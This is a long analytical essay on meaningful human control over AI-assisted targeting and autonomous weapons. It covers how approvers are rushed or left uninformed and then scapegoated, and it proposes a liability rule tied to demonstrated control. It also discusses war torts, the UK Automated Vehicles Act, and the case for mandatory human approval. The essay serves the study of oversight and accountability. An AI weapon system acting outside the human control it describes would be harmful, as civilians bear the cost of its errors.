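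Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision close to the moment of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that as a general requirement, because a person can control an outcome from far away or well in advance. They are less confident than Roorda that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks would keep autonomous weapons under control. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who listed what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon. The list includes whether the weapon could obey the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well trained its operators were. A general who follows a procedure requiring all these checks may still not understand the answers.

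They also thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition when attacking without supervision in disorderly places. They call tracking and tracing necessary conditions, not sufficient ones, so the closed road case shows only that their theory does not rule out control without a human approver.

### Making the conditions usable

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) examines the tracking condition using cars that can drive themselves part of the time, such as Teslas on Autopilot. It orders human reasons by how close they are to the vehicle's behaviour. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, gives an example of each kind, from closest to most distant: steering is an operational reason, overtaking is tactical, going home is strategic, and respecting the rules of the road is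 moral.

In the strike cell, the operational reason is to hit the marked vehicle, the tactical reason is to hit it before it reaches cover, the strategic reason is to cut the enemy's supplies, and the moral reason is to spare civilians. When the approver clicks and the missile hits the marked vehicle, the system has responded perfectly to the operational reason, which is the closest to the action, but has failed the moral reason, which is the most distant. An official who says the weapon did exactly what its operator commanded may be telling the truth only about the operational level.

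Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a designer can work on.

The first is an explicit statement of where the system should and should not operate on moral grounds, as well as where it technically can. For example, software may be able to classify vehicles on a public road, but it may still be wrong to rely on it there while buses are running.

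People and software also need compatible models of the situation and of each other's limits. Patriot crews lacked this compatibility in 2003, when an order to ready the launchers ended in a shootdown.

The third property addresses scapegoating directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that the people involved should not be there merely to take the blame when something goes wrong, as an "ethical or legal scapegoat". They borrow a rule from research on human-machine systems, which one can write as

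responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer only for what they have the authority to do, and have authority only over what they are able to do. Giving someone the final say does not satisfy this rule if they cannot use it well. One example is a manager who merely signs off on the candidates that hiring software recommends.

The rule has to be applied to each task separately. The approver with the grey rectangle could not identify the vehicle, so they should not answer for failing to identify it. But they could have refused the strike, and may have to answer for approving it when they knew they could not check it. An army must either give approvers the means to identify targets or assign responsibility for identification to someone who has those means.

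Last, there should be links in both directions between the system's actions and people's decisions. Whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to start from any outcome and find the decisions that led to it. This requires recording decisions made in design and policy as well as in use.

A group of engineers, designers and philosophers developed the four properties through discussion and illustrated them with cars and hiring software, but did not test them on weapons. The group considers all four necessary, though a system that has them all might still not be fully under human control.

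Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum designed a framework for autonomous weapons that combines control at three levels: the technical system, the people and procedures around it, and the institutions that govern them. They want the checks at each level to connect. A log of the software's errors, for example, is of little use if nobody in the unit reads it or no outside body can demand it. Autonomy causes the most trouble at the middle level while the weapon is operating, because military procedures largely depend on somebody still being able to give it orders. Verdiesen later added a method for turning abstract values into things an observer can check. In the strike cell, "approvers exercise judgment" might become "approvers open a second image before deciding".

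### Questions for a weapons reviewer

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could also use tracking and tracing to ask about human control. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* is another source of questions. It divides control over weapons into awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability.

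| Question | Good evidence | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where, when and against what may a unit use the system? | Written limits that the software or the command enforces | Operators will use good sense |
| If a vehicle is civilian, how often does the attack go ahead anyway? | Trials with known answers, with approvers working at their usual pace | Accuracy figures for the software alone |
| Which features does the software respond to? | Trials with unusual combinations, such as a minibus in a military convoy | Good results on pictures like those in its training set |
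| Does the crew know what its next order will make the system do? | Exercises in which the mode changes without warning | A paragraph in the manual |
| Can approvers do the things people would blame them for not doing? | Time, a second source, and refusals that commanders accepted | The approver has the final say |
| Who knows how the system fails and also accepts that they answer for it? | A named person with the power to suspend its use | Everyone shares the responsibility |
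| Could an investigator find out who set each limit? | Logs of settings, orders and requests for more time | A log of approvals only |
| Who outside the unit checks how it uses the system? | A body that can read the logs during the operation | The unit reviews itself |

A reviewer could ask these questions about a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. The questions do not include whether a human approves each attack. Human approval would improve the answers to several of them if the approver had time and a second source of information, but to almost none if the approver had neither.

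### Does a weapon have to respond to reasons?

Wood, who defends some weapons that nobody can stop after launch, thinks the tracking condition demands too much. In Wood's example, someone sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a visiting colleague has an illness that cold makes worse. The thermostat doesn't respond to the colleague's illness, but the person who set it still controls it and has just been forgetful. Likewise, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. Wood adds that weapons cannot respond to reasons and that no law requires them to.

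The tracking condition applies to people and equipment together. The thermostat and its forgetful owner, taken as one system, did not respond to the colleague's illness, even though they could have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system needs no general moral understanding to meet the condition. Fencing off an area and choosing the right time to operate can do much to satisfy it.

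Wood's examples show that people can be to blame when tracking fails. The person who fires into the air is responsible, and so is the engineer who lays a mine on a farmer's path. An army therefore cannot excuse a strike by saying that its weapon was not under meaningful human control, because someone may have done wrong by deploying it.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the answer varies from case to case, depending on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. Suppose a commander wants every troop carrier on the road destroyed by noon, but the government has forbidden strikes near bus routes, and humanitarian law would permit some of those strikes. A weapon that tracks the commander's reasons would then fail to track the government's.

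For weapons, there is a reasonable way to rank these reasons. Humanitarian law binds both the commander and the state, and a state may set stricter limits for its own forces. A reviewer can therefore require a weapon to respond first to the law, then to the state's orders, and to the commander's aims only within those limits. This ranking does not come from the theory. Ordering reasons by their closeness to the missile's behaviour does not produce it either, because the most distant reason may matter most.

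*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must respond to *normative* reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an action, and not just to whatever motivates the people in charge. But many moral theories hold that such reasons belong to nobody in particular. On a consequentialist view, for example, the passengers' deaths would be a reason for anyone to prevent the strike. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes, tracking such reasons cannot establish whose reasons they are, so it cannot help to assign responsibility.

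A defender of the theory could give up the claim that tracking assigns responsibility. Tracking would then test whether an arrangement is good enough to use, and tracing would identify who is responsible for using it. The theory would claim less than it originally did but lose very little practical value, because none of the questions in the table relies on tracking to identify a culprit.

### A remote person, or a convenient one

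Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the design or use of a weapon. That person might be an engineer who left the manufacturer years before a strike. An army could also appoint an officer to read the test results and sign a statement accepting responsibility, and the weapon would seem to pass the test. If that officer had no power to prevent its use, the army would have created a scapegoat in advance.

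In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini want humans to keep three roles, as a "fail-safe actor", an "accountability attractor" and a "moral agency enactor". A fail-safe actor can prevent a malfunction from doing harm. Someone who attracts accountability without that ability is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

The rule about responsibility, authority and ability is the best protection against this, because the officer who only signs has neither authority nor ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want everybody who makes a morally important decision about design, deployment or use to understand its effects, rather than just one person somewhere. They acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original condition. The requirement would cover the commander who settled on 20 seconds. A remote engineer may still deserve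 blame, for example for hiding test results, but finding one no longer excuses the people who used the weapon.

### How much is enough

Both conditions come in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, but they don't give a number. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't give one either, and say that deciding how much of each property is enough takes careful study of the particular situation.

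Choosing what to count is also difficult. In the invented test of a thousand recommendations, the approver with 20 seconds let 80 wrong attacks through. Suppose all 80 were on civilian vehicles, and that 10,000 civilian vehicles passed the unit's sensors in that time. The unit then attacked 0.8 per cent of the civilian vehicles it saw, but 8.4 per cent of its attacks hit civilian vehicles. A spokesperson would quote the first figure and a victim's lawyer the second, and the tracking condition does not specify which to use. The first figure also falls when more civilian vehicles pass, even if the unit kills just as many people, so a reviewer should insist on seeing both.

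Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules that vary the level of control with the mission, so they would not want a single threshold. A reviewer can also compare two arrangements without a threshold. In the invented test, giving the approver ten minutes made the unit track better, since 40 wrong attacks got through instead of 80.

Methods for measuring human control are further along for cars than for weapons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines records of what drivers do in partly automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. Both kinds of data would also be useful for people who approve the use of weapons, since people can feel in control of a process they barely influence.

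### Bad reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider human control necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be morally acceptable. They give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say that the tracking condition holds because the weapon responds to her reasons, and the tracing condition holds because she understands the weapon.

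This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which refers to the *moral* reasons relevant in the circumstances. The main reason against the attack was that it would be a crime, and the weapon did not respond to that. If only normative reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition. Their verdict is more useful than their definition for assigning blame, because it would be absurd for the commander to argue in her defence that the attack was out of human control.

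If the Israeli officers' allegations about Lavender are true, the strikes that killed families at home may have responded quite well to the reasons of the people who set the army's rules, so the tracking condition could be met even though the approvals were nominal.

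## Making the operator's liability depend on demonstrated control

Tracking and tracing help a reviewer decide whether an army should use a targeting system. After a strike goes wrong, a court or disciplinary board must decide the narrower question of whether to punish a particular approver. It could avoid scapegoating by punishing approvers only if they had real control and misused it.

### The rule and where its parts come from

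Written out as law, the rule would make an approver liable for a wrongful strike only if all of these conditions held:

1. They had enough information about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the attack was lawful.
2. They had enough time to use that information.
3. Their training had covered how the software fails as well as how to operate it.
4. The interface worked, and it showed the information clearly.
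5. They had the authority to refuse, and refusing would not have harmed them.
6. They were nevertheless at fault, because they knew the strike was wrong or approved it carelessly.

If the failure of any of the first five conditions contributed to the mistake, liability would pass to whoever set that condition, provided they were also at fault. For example, the commander who chose 20 seconds would be liable for the time allowed, and the people who designed the training would be liable for what it left out.

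Because the failure must have contributed to the mistake, an approver who saw commuters at the windows and approved anyway couldn't escape liability by pointing out that they had missed half a training course.

The conditions for liability also have to match the accusation. A board could punish the approver who saw only a grey rectangle for approving without knowing what the target was, but not for the more serious fault of failing to recognise a minibus.

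The rule limits punishment, including reprimands and dismissals. An approver who avoids punishment would still have to explain the decision to an inquiry. This is consistent with *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, in which Reed starts from the premise that when people are killed, other people must answer for it.

Most of the parts come from writers who were trying to define control. Article 36 asked for information, the robot arms control committee ICRAC for time and a way to abort, and Horowitz and Scharre for trained operators. The December draft in Geneva asked for understandable interfaces. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues connected control to blame by saying that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. Longo applies the same principle to drone swarms. He also cites Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a supervisor needs the power to affect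 the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The idea of looking further back for responsibility comes from the tracing condition. The rest is a reconstruction, including the protection for people who refuse, the requirement that a failed condition contributed to the mistake, the transfer of legal liability and the way the parts fit together.

### The rule applied to the minibus

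The rule gives a different result for each of the three versions of the strike.

| Version | Condition that failed | The approver | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver ignored a second drone's picture | Possibly none | Liable for not looking | The commander, if they knew approvers skipped the picture and did nothing |
| The screen showed only a grey rectangle | Information, and training if instructors had vouched for the label | Not liable for missing the minibus; liable for approving blindly only if they knew better and could safely refuse | Whoever put approvers in front of that screen and taught them to trust it |
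| The commander refused a request for another minute | Time, and perhaps freedom to refuse | Liable only for approving despite doubts, if refusal was a real option | The commander who refused the extra minute |

The version with the second drone shows a weakness in the rule. If every condition held, no liability passes to anyone else, so a commander who tolerated the skipping for months would escape liability, and the rule could itself make the approver a scapegoat. The rule therefore needs a further provision that an approver's liability does not excuse anyone else's fault.

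In the version where the commander refused more time, the operator's liability depends on what would have happened to them for withholding approval. Even if the unit's manual says that any approver may refuse, the condition was not met if the last two people who did so lost their posts within a month.

### What the law already requires

Criminal courts already set a high bar for convicting people who approve strikes. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examines how international law would assign responsibility when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law of war. The same war crimes law would also apply to a person who approves a strike.

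Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". Under that article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker acted "wilfully", which can be a broader standard. The table applies both standards to someone who approves the strike on the minibus.

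| The approver's state of mind | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime under Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|
| Means to kill the civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Is practically certain that they are civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a risk that they are civilians and accepts it | Probably not, but lawyers disagree | Yes, according to the ICRC and international tribunals, though some lawyers disagree |
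| Carelessly fails to think about the risk | No | No |
| Could not have foreseen the mistake | No | No |

Suppose an approver knows that one label in ten is wrong and approves 40 grey rectangles in a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 is wrong is about 98.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). The approver can be practically certain of making a mistake that day, but knows only that each particular vehicle has a one-in-ten chance of being mislabelled. A prosecutor would probably have to prove what the approver knew about the minibus itself, so the approver's conduct would count at most as accepting a risk.

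Failing to take precautions is also not a war crime in itself, Bo and colleagues point out, although it can help to prove that a commander meant to hit civilians. Failing to call up the second drone's picture would therefore not be enough for a conviction. It is also unsettled whether a supervisor who fails to stop an unlawful attack commits a war crime, because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Approving a strike is an act, so an approver cannot rely on that uncertainty. Requiring approval therefore has a small legal advantage over allowing a veto, but only when the approver has a guilty state of mind.

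The conditional rule would therefore change little in The Hague. It would matter more in national courts and disciplinary boards, because some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and others treat a failure to take precautions as an administrative or disciplinary matter. Bo and colleagues note that automation bias, confusing interfaces and opaque software can make negligence hard to prove, because they may keep users from becoming aware of a risk. Users may also assume that those who developed and tested a weapon before them acted in good faith. Present law can thus excuse an approver for many of the same reasons as the conditional rule, but it mostly lacks the further step of pursuing whoever created the excuse.

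Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the court's version of command responsibility, comes closest to that step. Under it, a military commander can be guilty without knowing of the troops' crimes, if they should have known. It is much easier to prove that a commander should have known than to prove intent. The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias, whom Bo and colleagues cite, would count a commander as negligent for not installing an available update that would have made a weapon more accurate.

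But Heller's point about the soldier who mistook an ambulance for a tank applies here too. An approver who honestly believed the "hostile" label has committed no crime for the commander to prevent, so the approver's excuse also protects the commander. The conditional rule reverses this by making the approver's excuse a reason to examine the commander's own conduct.

Holding the people who made the software criminally liable is harder still. Under the Rome Statute, they must have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" a war crime, and developers rarely have that purpose. They may also have done much of their work before the war began, which makes it harder to connect to the armed conflict. Transferring liability to a supplier who hid test results would therefore require a new offence in national law.

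### The British law on self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a car and could take control of it while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. If the car breaks a traffic law, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way it drove. These provisions were not yet in force when the Act became law in May 2024.

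Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the protection depends on a minister first deciding that the car can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in particular locations and circumstances. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must state where the feature may operate, how people switch it on and off, and whether it needs a user-in-charge.

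Each car must also have an authorised self-driving entity, an organisation responsible for how it drives. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the entity appoints a manager to give regulators the information they need, and regulators can fine the entity or order it to put things right. Misrepresenting or withholding information that matters for safety can be a crime. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose four-year review led to the Act, had found that existing offences such as corporate manslaughter left gaps.

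The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as staying awake and in the driving seat. The car may issue a transition demand, which PACTS (2024), a British road safety body, describes as a timed demand to take control. The immunity lasts until the transition period ends. After that, the user is liable like any driver, except where the offence results from certain breaches by the car. Users also lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car to use the feature where it is not authorised.

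Several of these provisions would suit a strike cell. An army could be required to state where its software may recommend targets and how much time approvers must get, before any commander is in a hurry. It could name the person responsible for the software's errors and make it an offence to hide those errors. Britain also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that suggests drivers need not pay attention, because they might then rely on it too much. An instructor who tells approvers that the software's label is almost never wrong creates the same danger.

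However, copying the Act would leave the approver worse off. The Department for Transport distinguishes self-driving from driver assistance, where the driver must watch the road and remains responsible throughout. Software that needs a human to approve each strike resembles driver assistance, so by analogy the approver would be responsible for everything. The Act would not have protected someone like Uber's safety driver, because her job was to watch a test car that nobody had certified to drive without monitoring. The conditional rule goes further because it protects people whose job is to monitor a machine but who lack the means to do it.

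A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is a closer match. A government could, for example, authorise the weapon for warships in open sea and protect commanders who use it only there. Bo and colleagues report a similar suggestion about weapons reviews, whose recommendations can pass into troops' manuals. Using the weapon outside the circumstances in the manual can then help to prove intent or knowledge.

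War differs from driving in ways that weaken the model. An enemy may disguise lorries as buses as soon as it learns what a weapon's sensors look for, whereas other drivers do not disguise their vehicles to fool a self-driving car. A regulator can also judge a car against a careful and competent driver because millions of people drive, but armies have few reliable records of how careful approvers perform. The bigger difference is that the British government regulates a separate company, while an army may approve its own weapon, use it and then investigate the result. If the weapon hits a bus by mistake, the passengers' families are probably in another country and cannot vote out the minister.

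### Accepting responsibility in advance

Philosophers have proposed a simpler solution, which is to have a person agree beforehand to answer for the weapon. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens advocated a version of this in 2015, and Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed another in 2022, which they call a moral gambit. In their version, people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted, and by going ahead they accept moral responsibility for that outcome too.

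Chomanski (2023) explains in *A Moral Bind?* that Taddeo and Blanchard attach safeguards to the gambit. The weapon's workings must be interpretable, and the people deciding whether to use it must understand it and weigh the risks and benefits. There must also be audits and ways to remedy mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, so they are not proposing it for the strike on the minibus.

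The conditional rule holds people responsible only for what they could control, while the gambit also holds them responsible for what they could not, because they agreed to the risk. That is reasonable for a general who could have chosen not to use the weapon. It would be unfair to a junior approver who signs because the army ordered them into the strike cell, and whose signature would make them a scapegoat in advance. A sensible combination would let only senior people take the gambit and require them to do so for each condition they set, so that the commander who chose 20 seconds would have accepted responsibility for that choice.

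Chomanski doubts that armies would hold such people to their word. He imagines a high-ranking officer, Jay, who takes the gambit and loses. If Jay is morally responsible, he should normally face some adverse legal, professional or reputational consequence, but Chomanski argues that in practice he probably won't. Chomanski's main example is the 2021 Kabul drone strike, after which two senior commanders recommended punishing no one and the defence secretary agreed. He also quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on American military justice in Afghanistan, which said that the system relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial even when it might call their own conduct into question. He thinks the public is unlikely to correct this because voters know little about foreign policy and few reporters cover the Pentagon full-time.

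This is evidence about one country's armed forces, and the same forces disciplined 16 people after Kunduz, including a general. But Chomanski's argument is about incentives, and it applies at least as strongly to the conditional rule. An army loses little by excusing an approver. Moving the liability up to a commander requires the agreement of other commanders, who may have set similar deadlines themselves. If the same chain of command decides both questions, it may excuse approvers without holding commanders liable. Somebody outside that chain, such as an independent prosecutor, would have to decide who set the conditions.

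### War torts

In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states be liable for "war torts", serious breaches of humanitarian law, even if no individual was at fault. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation.

This would suit the passengers' families, who would not need to know whether the approver or the commander was to blame. It also suits modern targeting, where a breach may come from many small failures by people who each did almost nothing wrong. States are already responsible in principle for their forces' unlawful acts and omissions. But Bo and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether an unintended strike counts as a breach. Families would also need a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over the state, and few have access to one.

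War torts might also reduce scapegoating, because an army that has to pay regardless of what the inquiry finds gains less by blaming an approver. But a rich army might treat the payments as a running cost and keep the 20-second limit, and compensation would not require anyone to remove the commander who chose that limit. Crootof's proposal and the conditional rule therefore work better together. *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats the responsibility of states and of individuals as complementary. If a lost bus drives onto a closed road and nobody is at fault, the conditional rule rightly punishes no one, but the state should still pay.

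### Objections

The most serious objection is that an army could use the rule to escape responsibility. If approvers are liable only when they have control, a commander could protect them from liability just by keeping them uninformed and rushed.

The transfer of liability is supposed to prevent this, because each missing condition is grounds for a case against whoever was responsible for it. That works if one commander set the deadline and trained the crew. It works less well if headquarters set the deadline, a training command wrote the course, a company designed the screen and a ministry cut the budget, because each can say that the others' part was decisive. An army should therefore name someone responsible for each condition before it uses the system, much as Britain requires a named entity for each self-driving car. If no one is on record for a condition, the officer who ordered the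 system into use should be responsible for it. This default is harsh, but officers can avoid it by asking for the names before they give the order.

A legislature would do harm if it adopted only the protection for approvers. Approvers could no longer be made scapegoats, but there might be nobody to punish after a strike like the one on the minibus.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because the rule depends on what was on a screen, which sensors were nearby and how often the software makes mistakes, and armies classify all of this. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators usually depend on a state's willingness to share evidence, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. Judges and inspectors with security clearance could see the records without publishing them. The families would then have to trust people they did not choose, although they could learn the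 verdict and who set the conditions.

A lawyer might also object that soldiers already have enough defences. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses someone if it means they lacked the required state of mind. A superior's order can excuse a war crime if the soldier was legally bound to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. These defences might well protect the approver with the grey rectangle and the one whose commander refused to allow another minute.

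Criminal defences protect approvers against conviction, but approvers may face other penalties. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot director in 2003 did not need to prove a war crime, and an officer can lose a career over a mistake that no court would consider. A defence that clears one person also does not start a case against anyone else. The conditional rule would apply to disciplinary decisions like the board's, and it would require the board to ask who had created the conditions in which the approver made the mistake.

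### Who has to prove what

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, people who claim immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. If they claim the car's breach caused the offence, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the question. The prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

Approvers should carry less of the burden of proof than drivers, because the army chose the screen, the deadline and the training, and it holds the records. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the first five conditions held and that the approver was at fault. A disciplinary board could accept a lower standard of proof but should also put the burden on the army. But if the approver alleges a threat that no record shows, such as a commander's remark in a corridor about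 people who refuse, the approver should have to offer some evidence of it, and the army should then have to disprove it.

It would be unfair to convict a commander of a crime merely because a log was missing. But a disciplinary board could presume that a condition failed unless the army can show that it held, and require the commander to explain the missing record. Losing or hiding the log would then protect the approver and expose the commander, who is usually better able to preserve it.

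The records would have to cover much more than the moment of approval:

| Condition | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|
| Information | A recording of the approver's screen, and a list of the other sensors available at that moment |
| Time | When the recommendation appeared, when the approver responded, any requests for more time and how many other recommendations were waiting |
| Training | What the course taught, which difficult cases the approver practised and what error rates the army knew |
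| Interface | The software version, fault reports and trials with real users |
| Freedom to refuse | Past refusals, and what happened afterwards to the people who refused |
| Fault | What the approver looked at, compared with what careful approvers do in tests |

Each record should also show who set the condition and when. At the 2018 Geneva talks, Britain called for an auditable trail of the people who decided to field a weapon and their assessments of whether it suited a particular operation. Longo cites work on tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them. These matter because the people with the most reason to alter a log may be in charge of it.

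The opacity of machine learning complicates investigations, but it matters less for judging the approver than for judging the supplier. An investigator can replay the grey rectangle the approver saw and the 20 seconds they had to decide, without knowing how the network arrived at "hostile". Test results may be better evidence about the supplier than the log from one strike.

The records should also cover days without incidents. Critics cited by Bo and colleagues say that military inquiries tend to treat each incident separately and so miss recurring problems. Only a log of many strikes would show, for example, that approvers skipped the second drone's picture nine times out of ten.

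With so much recorded, approvers may stop admitting doubts or asking for help if they expect a lawyer to replay every hesitation. The British Act deals with a similar problem by appointing inspectors who investigate accidents to prevent new ones, not to establish blame. Regulators decide on sanctions separately. An army could likewise keep what approvers tell safety investigators out of disciplinary hearings, which would rely instead on the screen recordings and the orders.

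## The case that mandatory approval is worth the risk of scapegoating

Armies may never make an approver's liability depend on real control, and junior approvers may sometimes take blame that belongs to the commanders who rushed them. A defender of mandatory approval could still want to keep the requirement, because wrongly ending an officer's career is a smaller loss than killing a busload of people. Whether the trade is worth making depends on what approval achieves, and its defenders give at least six reasons for requiring it.

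### Catching errors

Approvers stop some wrong attacks. Even the approver with 20 seconds in the invented test stopped 20 out of 100. Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep somebody checking even if software made fewer mistakes overall than people do. Software that is better on average can still make mistakes no soldier would. For example, researchers who deliberately tried to fool image-recognition software got it to mistake school buses for ostriches.

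*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law article about people who supervise algorithms, gives a civilian example. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not respond. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the program's accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human had reviewed the case.

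The reviewers were probably not responsible for the whole difference. If they had started with the same mix of cases as the program, they would have had to reject at least 94 per cent of the wrong accusations to bring the error rate down to 44 per cent. People rarely check software that well, so the reviewers' cases probably differed from the program's. An error rate of 44 per cent would also be appalling for a strike cell.

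The best objection to mandatory approval is that waiting for it can kill people too. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about AI in that war, argues that requiring approval for every interception during a mass attack can cause more deaths than letting a supervised system fire. Catching errors is therefore a good reason for approval only when there is time to wait and the approver has something to check the target against.

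### Slowing the attacks

Requiring approval also limits the pace of attacks to the speed at which people can think. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as a benefit because it makes opposing weapons less likely to react to each other so fast that they start a war by accident. Crootof and colleagues call it "friction" and suggest regulators could slow high-frequency trading the same way, by requiring a person to approve each trade.

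How much friction approval creates depends on how long each decision takes. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and humans then validate the targets. An approver could review 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift at 20 seconds each, or 48 at ten minutes each. A commander who finds approval too slow can shorten the time or add approvers, so only a minimum time for each decision would preserve the benefit of that friction.

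A government that wants fewer attacks could instead limit the number of strikes per day, which would slow the army down without creating a scapegoat. A defender of mandatory approval would reply that a daily limit holds back good and bad attacks alike, while an approver can spend more time on the doubtful ones.

### Refusing an unlawful order

A human approver can refuse when a commander orders a strike on a bus that everyone in the room knows is full of civilians. Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous weapons lack the capacity to relent. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how people lose their inhibitions about mass violence when an authority sanctions it, the work becomes a series of routine steps that leave few moments for moral doubt, and the victims come to seem less than human.

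Renic and Schwarz think that autonomous weapons intensify all three processes, because operators defer to the machine as they would to a superior, each person handles a small technical task, and the system represents the target as a pattern in data. As a result, the people who run the system lose some of their moral agency, and the people it targets lose their standing as individuals.

Renic and Schwarz's historical cases show that human decision-makers do not guarantee restraint. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers came to see almost anyone in a conical hat or loose clothes as a possible enemy. In the later American drone programme, an intelligence source said that a target was "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Renic and Schwarz concede that people often fail to show restraint, but reply that people are at least capable of it.

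An approver's capacity for doubt is worth little if it goes unused, and clicking through hundreds of labels a day leaves no room for it. It still has some value against a criminal commander. Such a commander would need only a few willing people to launch autonomous weapons, but under mandatory approval would need someone's consent to every attack, and any approver might refuse or report the order. This safeguard, which is separate from catching software errors, works only if approvers know the purpose of the attack and can refuse without losing their posts.

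### Expecting to answer for it

People who expect to justify their decisions tend to take more care, as flight simulator experiments found. A defender of mandatory approval could argue that the threat of blame keeps approvers alert, even if the blame sometimes falls on the wrong person.

But blame makes people careful only if being careful protects them from it. Suppose the approvers in a strike cell learn that the army punishes whoever's name is on a bad strike, whether or not that person opened the second drone's picture. They then have less reason to open it. Those who can transfer will leave, and those who stay may refuse targets at random or approve whatever their commander seems to want. Scapegoating therefore weakens the care that mandatory approval is supposed to produce.

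### A place for investigators to start

Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about what happens in court when nobody approved a strike. The commander can claim that nobody could have predicted how the software misread the scene. The engineers can say that their part was small and that they couldn't test the weapon for every battlefield. The two scholars argue that a court can still justly convict somebody if humans have enough control over the choice of target. A named approver can also tell investigators what was on the screen and whether anyone asked for more time.

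The danger is that investigators stop there. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues recount that the ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed crew members at different stations to take over the steering without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the mistake. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It also set aside almost $500 million to install an altered version of the system on its destroyers over ten years. No one who developed or deployed the system is known to have faced consequences.

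The captain had chosen the mode and was in charge of the ship, so some blame was fair. But having an obvious person to charge did not lead the Navy to hold the system's developers responsible. A signed launch order or a good log would also give investigators a place to start, so their need for a starting point is a stronger reason to keep records of every human decision than to require a human decision at the moment of attack.

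### The wrong to the person killed

Unlike the earlier reasons, the last one does not depend on results and would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote Sparrow's argument that when an autonomous weapon picks a target, "there is no one who decides" whether that person should live or die, which Sparrow finds profoundly disrespectful. Renic and Schwarz locate the wrong in how the target was chosen, by a system that cannot weigh what a human life is worth. They point out that the wrong cannot lie in the explosion, since a remotely piloted drone may carry the same missile.

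The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a robot following its algorithm is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The victim also has a complaint against the people involved. Most people would think a man disrespectful if he released a lion into a crowded street, even though the lion itself is not.

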